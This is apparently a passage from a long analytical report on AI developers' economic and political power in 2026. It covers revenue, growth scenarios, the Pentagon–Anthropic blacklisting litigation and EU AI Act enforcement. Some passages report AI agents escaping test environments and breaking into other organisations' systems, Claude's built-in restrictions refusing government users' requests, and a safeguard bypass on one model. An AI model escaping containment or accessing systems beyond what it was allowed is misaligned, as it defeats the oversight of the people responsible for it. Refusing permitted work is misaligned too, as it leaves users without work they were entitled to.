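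The damage can spread beyond one company. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reported that worries about OpenAI's revenue contributed to a sell-off in December 2026 in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their listing price that week, though they had earlier fallen below it. Investors who give up on one developer may move their money to another, and the cycle would then continue with fewer companies.

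### Who keeps the profit

Neither developer in the table made a profit, but both still paid their suppliers. Chip makers such as Nvidia gain whichever developer wins, as long as developers in general can raise money and few other firms can make comparable chips. Cloud companies are more exposed because they own the data centres, and a half-empty data centre still costs money if a large tenant can't pay. Oracle, for example, has OpenAI as a major customer.

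Firms that use AI may gain more than the firms that develop it if developers keep undercutting one another. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which American AI systems instruct workers in German factories on how to build robots. If one American company supplies the AI, it can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several compete, the German firms that own the factories might keep most of the gains.

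Those firms also compete with one another. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that higher productivity sets off an arms race. If an AI company sells to both sides in a lawsuit and each can then produce ten times as many documents, neither is better placed to win.

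Profit tends to go to the part of the supply chain that is hardest to replace, and in 2026 that was not the developers. But profit is an imperfect measure of power, because a company that loses money every quarter can still decide what its models do and for whom, as long as somebody finances it.

### From economic weight to political power

For a state, the simplest benefit of a large AI industry is tax revenue. Developers that lose money pay little tax on profits, so for now their home governments collect more from salaries, profitable suppliers and investors' gains. This gives a country a reason to want chip makers and data centres within its borders as well as AI laboratories.

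Private wealth could become easier to turn into power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. To carry out a large project, a billionaire now has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to join and get them to work together, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. The billionaire could copy AI workers as fast as they could pay for computing, and those workers would do work that people might refuse. At the same time, ordinary people would lose bargaining power because nobody would need their labour.

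Hadshar worries about a future in which elections still take place, but political parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Voters get generous state payments and have little reason to object. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. Her argument therefore depends on AI that can replace most human workers, and today's lobbying by technology companies is only weak evidence for it.

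A company that governments depend on has influence even without lobbying. Forethought's essay describes a dominant developer that makes the government rely heavily on its services, then warns that breaking it up would cause severe economic damage. The share sell-off of December 2026 was a mild example of such exposure, as one company's disappointing sales helped push down stock markets in Seoul and Tokyo. That exposure gives several governments a reason to keep the company in business.

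Wealth also provokes opposition. Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that the American dockworkers' union stopped port automation, even though other countries had automated their ports. The office workers whom AI now threatens are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers, who are a small group concentrated in a few places. Leicht also thinks that technology companies made themselves vulnerable by allying with one American party, since the other may take revenge when it returns to power. A single disaster could hurt the companies even more, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt nuclear power.

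### Choosing who may use the strongest models

A developer can also exercise power by refusing to sell. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Such limits have a good safety reason, because a system that finds weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers. Early access gives trusted defenders time to fix those weaknesses.

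The developer still has to decide who counts as trusted. A bank or foreign government that it excludes can't get the same protection by offering more money, and may have to use weaker tools against attackers. Although no legislature gave the developer this role, its decision resembles granting a licence.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, criticised the related idea that governments should stop companies from releasing dangerous models. They argued that such bans restrict toolmakers and the many people with legitimate uses, when the real problem is the few who intend harm. They were more favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They were criticising governments, but people outside the permitted group lose the same access when a company decides who can use a model, and they can't vote the company out.

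This form of power lasts only while nobody else offers something similar. Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries, especially states, can match the best systems within months. Restricting access also means giving up revenue. OpenAI was preparing models for the cybersecurity market just as its sales stalled, so it had a commercial reason to give more customers access. A developer under pressure from investors may find it hard to withhold its most valuable product from willing buyers.

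### How one country could outgrow the rest

Economic growth might give a country decisive power without threats or war. Forethought published an essay, which its author calls speculative, on whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else.

Today, a country that becomes richer doesn't automatically get more workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on building more of them, which would produce more output to reinvest. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth this much.

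Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. One that starts twice as big as another stays twice as big forever. The essay instead uses an equation in which growth depends on the square of output *y*:

dy/dt = k y²

Dividing by *y* shows that the percentage growth rate is *ky*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. For an economy that starts at size *y*₀, the solution is

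y(t) = y₀ / (1 − k y₀ t)

If *k* = 0.05 and the two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, the larger initially grows 10% a year and the smaller 5%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grow at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2 |

By the ninth year, the larger economy is growing at 100% a year and the smaller at about 9%. In the tenth year, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so at best it describes a period before some physical limit slows growth. The equation also leaves out trade and imitation, so each economy grows only from its own output.

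The ratio takes five years to go from 2 to 3, then almost doubles between the eighth year and the ninth. Rivals who waited until the gap looked dangerous would have very little time to respond.

### Trade, supply chains and imitation

Trade changes the result. Suppose the economy of size 2 faces three economies of size 1 that trade freely enough to grow as a single economy of size 3. After five years the leader has reached 4, as before, but the bloc has reached 12, so the leader's share of the total has fallen from 40% to 25%. By this argument, a country can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output or belongs to a bloc that does.

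The United States produces about a quarter of world output. According to Forethought's essay, Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A quarter can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's can. It would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

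However, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States lost access to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. The essay assumes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third, so a country with 60% of the world economy would still have 60%. This result depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, the leader and the rest of the world would have equal output. A gradual separation would do less damage, and a leader strong enough to threaten separation might be able to demand trade on terms that preserved its advantage.

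The essay treats imitation as the most serious objection. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. A leader has to make its own discoveries, but others can copy them, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable if used abroad, and the new machines would end up there.

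To stop this, the American government would have to bar its companies from making very profitable sales, and some of the business would go to Chinese competitors. According to the essay, such an effort would most likely come either from a small group that had seized control of the state or from a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, with today's export controls on chips as a beginning.

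A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected secrets to be easier to keep once AI systems do the research. Human spies can't join a company staffed entirely by software, and no employee knows enough to take the secrets to a rival. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Customers could still copy what they buy, but the country could protect its best technology by selling only its second-best.

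Forethought's essay sets aside military responses by other countries. Leicht argues that states could turn to sabotage, tariffs or war if they came to believe their economies and security had no future. He cites Germany in 1914, which escalated towards war because it feared Russia's industrial growth. Some governments might instead give up much of their independence to try to join the winning side.

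Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer that no bloc forms. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

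An economic lead could also become permanent if the leading country claimed most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would catch up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it would stay ahead even with the same technology as everyone else. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of these resources, particularly if other countries saw what was at stake.

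### Could one company do it?

The essay describes this as unlikely but surprisingly plausible. A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps because it automated its own research first and then bought most of the available computing power. It would then control nearly all of the world's useful thinking but very few of its factories, because the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy.

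So the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it began with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, enough to overtake the rest of the world. The author expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, and at that rate the same growth would take about nine years. Few monopolies in such a competitive industry would last that long, and the government would have plenty of time to step in. The author later added that a burst of automated software research might produce much more capable AI first, making fast enough doubling more plausible.

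A company has one advantage over a country. It can refuse any sale that would help a competitor, while a government has to stop many separate companies from making such sales.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of growth behind these arguments. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but they think its effects will come slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (from their original essay, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In their view, better AI can't remove most obstacles to adoption, because retraining, regulation and reorganisation lie outside the technology. They think many institutions will have a chance to shape the outcome, because benefits and harms appear when people use AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

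They also distinguish access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. ChatGPT's first 100 million users were mostly curious early adopters, and a year later it apparently had only 200 million. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides about the essay, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

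The figures for 2026 fit parts of this view. PYMNTS reported that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about six times the earlier 200 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 0.1% of world output.

The growth rate is harder to reconcile with a process that takes decades. If that 0.1% tripled every year, it would pass 10% of today's world output in a little over four years. OpenAI's flat autumn shows that it isn't safe to assume such a pace, but it doesn't vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor either. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned against treating one release as evidence for their thesis, which is that adoption is slow, not that AI is reaching a limit. Revenue is also an incomplete test, because a firm can buy AI for years before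 it reorganises its work.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The early years might look much the same either way. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They also accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to change, and they address misuse with a separate argument about strengthening society's defences.

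Slow diffusion can still spread the gains unevenly. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. A growth gap of only 0.7 percentage points a year is enough to produce that change. If AI spreads slowly within the leading country, that country probably won't grow fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. If AI spreads quickly there and slowly everywhere else, imitation by other countries will do little to limit its lead.

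## How defence and intelligence bodies could gain control

A defence ministry can benefit from the best AI model without inventing it or earning money from it, if it can get what it wants from the company that did. Christiano thought a government would confiscate a dominant firm's assets long before the firm could take the world's resources. Seizure is the most drastic method, and security bodies also have several milder ones. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War) tried some of these on Anthropic within a few weeks. It excluded the company from military work but didn't get Anthropic's model on the terms the department wanted.

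### What security bodies can use

The simplest way for defence and intelligence bodies to gain control of AI is to buy it. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon started running Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms were already lenient, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and even carry out offensive cyber operations.

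Purchasing is a weak route to control because the Pentagon is too small a customer to get much by threatening to leave. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. By autumn 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year, so the agreement would have made up about 0.15% of them.

Secrecy lets an agency decide who knows what. A company needs a security clearance to work on classified projects, and the agency that grants it can revoke it. Cleared staff may see intelligence that competitors don't, and may have to hide their work from their own colleagues. But classification mostly covers information that the government owns or pays for. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, because American law treats them as secret even if a private person works them out alone. No similar law covers AI research in general.

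Governments can also compel companies to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a US president to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. The Act clearly helps a government get an existing product ahead of other customers, but it is much less clear that a president could use it to order a product the company refuses to make, such as a model trained to ignore the company's own limits.

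On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

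A letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that Anthropic complied but objected that the method was narrow, that other public models could do the same things without it, and that no developer could release anything under such a standard. The power to withdraw a product with a single letter is considerable, but the order gave no agency a better model. A security body that wanted to use such an order would also need another department to agree.

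An agency with early access to a model can use the head start to fix its own software and prepare attacks. Before Anthropic let outsiders use its Mythos model in April 2026, it briefed senior officials from several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Since June, developers have also been able to submit models for testing run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying. Taking part is voluntary, and a developer's strongest system may be one it uses only internally.

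Finally, security bodies command force. No company could stop soldiers from occupying a data centre, and the soldiers might come away with working copies of the models. They could not make the researchers build the next one. A seizure would also frighten the investors who pay for new data centres, so the threat of force is probably more useful to a government than its use. (Officers who turned that force on their own government would be staging a coup, which is a different route to power.)

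### The terms in dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

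Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records that its analysts have no time to read, but an AI system could read them all and build a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this. He made a narrower claim about weapons, that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

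The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action and commanders answer to an elected president, so a supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto without answering to anyone. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump. He thinks a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system leaves the armed forces unsure what the system will do.

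Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for the company to respond. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as answering that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

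Surveillance law may be out of date, which would weaken the Pentagon's argument. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the company can be trusted to set the limits, but voters have no say in who runs it.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the two limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second as essential.

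Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do business with Anthropic.

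The boycott threatened Anthropic much more than the lost contract did. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If Hegseth's statement had been applied literally, Anthropic could have lost its computing power as well as its customers, because big cloud and chip companies also sell to the military.

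The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered only national security systems. Michael had written a four-page memo to justify it, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

Civilian departments, including the Treasury and the State Department, began removing Claude within days. By mid-April, however, news outlets were reporting that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, about six weeks after the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk. The disagreement lasted into September, when a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick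 comments*, describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on the same day in March.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which grew out of a 2010 act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
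| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban across the government, Hegseth's boycott | None |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

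In California, Judge Rita Lin found little support for the government's claim of danger. The government had backed away from its suggestion that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and it can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. Judge Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to make a public example of a critic. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

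The government also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, as Mondaq notes in its summary of the ruling. Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, but still found his ban unlawful because it punished the company for its criticism and gave it no chance to respond first.

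The Washington judges had been more cautious from the start, and on 8 April they declined to suspend the designation. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the order. The judges gave more weight to the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war than to a limited financial loss for one company.

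In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to respond in an emergency.

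This can be true even though Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic can't change a model after delivery, but it does decide how to train the next one. The Pentagon tests every new model before approving it, which should reveal many unwanted refusals, though no test can cover every battlefield situation. The evidence of refusals is also weaker than it sounds. One well-known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem when it found out.

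The legal disagreement was largely about motive. The law in the California case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" one, which the majority took to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects that this reading turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor.

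Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a similar reason. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor will now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. If the ruling stands, this risk may matter more than what happens to Anthropic, because every developer builds some refusals into its models and the Pentagon could threaten any of them with the same label.

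Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

For now, Anthropic has kept its two limits and its right to do ordinary business with companies that also supply the military. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether that would have worked.

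It is also unclear how much the replacements differ from Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal just as Anthropic lost its own. In July it published principles under which its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On paper, these limits look at least as broad as the ones that got Anthropic blacklisted. Perhaps the wording gives the Pentagon more discretion, or perhaps Hegseth objected mainly to Anthropic arguing in public. An internal memo attributed to Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

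### Coordination and control

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's approach to advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

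The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day review of how the government should handle the technology. The review should end around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over models. Michael will build a system for developers to report break-ins and other incidents. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

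After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late notification or failure to take responsibility. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the Force met on 3 December with companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, and that together they set dates for some of its commitments.

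All of this is coordination, which means collecting information, settling who does what and giving several agencies a common position. Controlling a developer would require the power to give it orders and punish it for refusing. The Force has published no binding rule that a developer could break, so any punishment would have to come from an agency with its own legal powers.

Coordination can still turn into control because officials in the Force hold such powers in their other posts. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and take them to court, and the Pentagon has just won a ruling that lets it blacklist one. Michael's position is the most delicate because he wrote the memo calling Anthropic a hostile company and will now run the system through which Anthropic and its competitors report their failures. Developers may wonder whether he would use an honest report against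 them in a similar memo.

The Justice Department is closer to real coercion. On 5 November it announced its own task force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had set up in a memo dated 13 October. The task force includes the FBI and the department's antitrust and national security divisions, and replaces a smaller AI task force formed in January. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its duties, which include organising AI-related cases, recommending enforcement priorities and acting as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

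The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. Prosecutors can skip this step in an emergency. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders wants to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave. The task force mainly targets foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The memo creates no new crimes, and it also tells the task force to support innovation without burdensome regulation. But a central office that hears about every case could pursue one developer and leave another alone, which gives all developers a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

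### Between a contract and nationalisation

A government can gain a good deal of control over a developer without owning it.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Use of a model on agreed terms | Those terms, its other customers, its next model |
| Contract for all lawful uses | Any use that the law allows | Whether to sign, and how to train the model |
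| Testing and incident reports | Knowledge of what models can do and how they fail | Whether to release them |
| Export orders | Power to stop sales to certain people | What to build, and sales to everyone else |
| Priority orders | First claim on products or computing | Ownership, and business with other customers afterwards |
| Part ownership or seats on the board | A vote on major decisions, perhaps a veto | Daily management |
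| Nationalisation | Models, buildings and computers, plus any staff who stay | Nothing |

By late 2026 the US government had used or demanded everything in the first four rows and had threatened the fifth. It had also bought about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025, which set a precedent for part ownership of a technology company. Each further step looks small compared with the last, and the government could use a frightening incident to justify several at once.

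The most extreme option is a single state-led project that would absorb the leading laboratories. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to start a project like this before superintelligence arrives. Supporters argue that a single project would have only one set of secrets to protect and could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor. Unlike a chief executive, a democratic government also answers to voters.

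A merged project would also have more computing power, but the gain would be limited and would happen only once. If three developers of equal size combined all their resources, their largest training run could be three times as big. Training runs have been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a threefold increase equals roughly nine months of ordinary growth. China is about nine months behind the United States, so the merger could double the US lead, provided it didn't disrupt the work or provoke China into a similar effort.

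The main argument against a single project is that it concentrates power. With several laboratories, an official who wants to misuse AI needs one company to cooperate, and the others can expose or resist him. In a single project, whether AI is misused depends on the few people in charge. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against such a project for this reason in 2024, although they were unsure how it would affect security or the race with China. A military project could also alarm foreign governments more than a group of commercial software companies would, and researchers who joined a start-up might not stay to work for an army.

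Much of the disagreement arises because fear of a disaster caused by reckless competition gives people good reason to want one project, while fear of dictators gives them good reason to want several. It also matters whether a legislature funds and oversees the project or a president runs it in secret. Secrecy would make it much harder for outsiders to tell which arrangement they had.

### Slow adoption and private suppliers

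Defence and intelligence bodies have so far been slow to get new AI models, which is a reason to doubt that their weapons guarantee them control. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance, which is longer than the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. A model on a classified network also stays the same after delivery. To update Claude there, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon must test before anyone uses it.

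Replacing a supplier takes time. On 5 March the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Three months later it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The phase-out period was a sign that the Pentagon depended on Claude. It would have had little reason to keep using Claude for another six months if the model had been a likely tool of sabotage.

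The Pentagon could do without Claude only because other companies sold models that were nearly as good. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A government's bargaining position therefore depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. When developers are level, each has to worry that a competitor will accept the terms it refuses. A developer with a large lead could hold out for better terms, but the government would also have more reason to compel it to cooperate. The government's continued interest in Mythos hints at this, since officials kept discussing the model with Anthropic after blacklisting the company.

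Suppliers can also influence their buyers. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of the military technology America will need. Its leaders under Michael include Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy, and that in November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The groups fear that contractors will shape the recommendations on military spending. People also move between buyers and suppliers. Caroline Zier, who handles national security strategy at OpenAI, used to be deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence.

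The officials, advisers and suppliers inside "the security state" want different things, so it is not well described as a single actor. This does not prove that companies control the Pentagon.

### China

Chinese security bodies have stronger legal powers over developers. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies must allow Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and the state sometimes buys a very small stake that gives it influence. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The government also has a long-standing policy of steering civilian technology towards military use. A Chinese developer that refused the army's terms would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the defence ministry.

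Outsiders know much more about these legal powers than about how officials apply them to AI laboratories or what they obtain, because agencies don't publish their demands and companies don't discuss them. Legal power also can't make up for a shortage of chips, and American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Several of those developers release their best models with open weights, so the Chinese army gets them at the same time as its rivals.

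If the Chinese state gains decisive power through AI, Communist Party leaders may hold that power rather than generals or spies. The army answers to the party, not the government, through a commission that the party's leader heads. Party leaders have spent decades making sure that no armed or secret service can act without them. They would have strong reasons to keep the most powerful AI systems under their command too.

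## What regulators, courts and legislatures can decide

A medicines agency can block almost any new drug because the manufacturer has to show it the trial results and can't sell the drug without a licence. The drug also stays the same while officials decide. A regulator with the same power over AI developers could determine much of how the transition happens within its territory, even without its own AI models or military force.

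To be decisive in this way, a regulator has to know what systems developers have, including those they use only internally. It also has to be able to refuse or withdraw permission and enforce that decision faster than the technology advances. Speed matters more with AI than with drugs because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. If a ban takes six months to take effect, anyone may already be able to download a comparable model.

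### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a medicines law, although developers need no licence before they release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If Anthropic sold for a full year at its autumn rate of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

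So far the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers against general-purpose models. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information (on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

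The Commission still lacks some of the information it needs. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Stronger legal powers to demand information wouldn't help in those cases, because the companies don't have it either.

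It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accept that reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have little power over a powerful system that stayed inside the laboratory.

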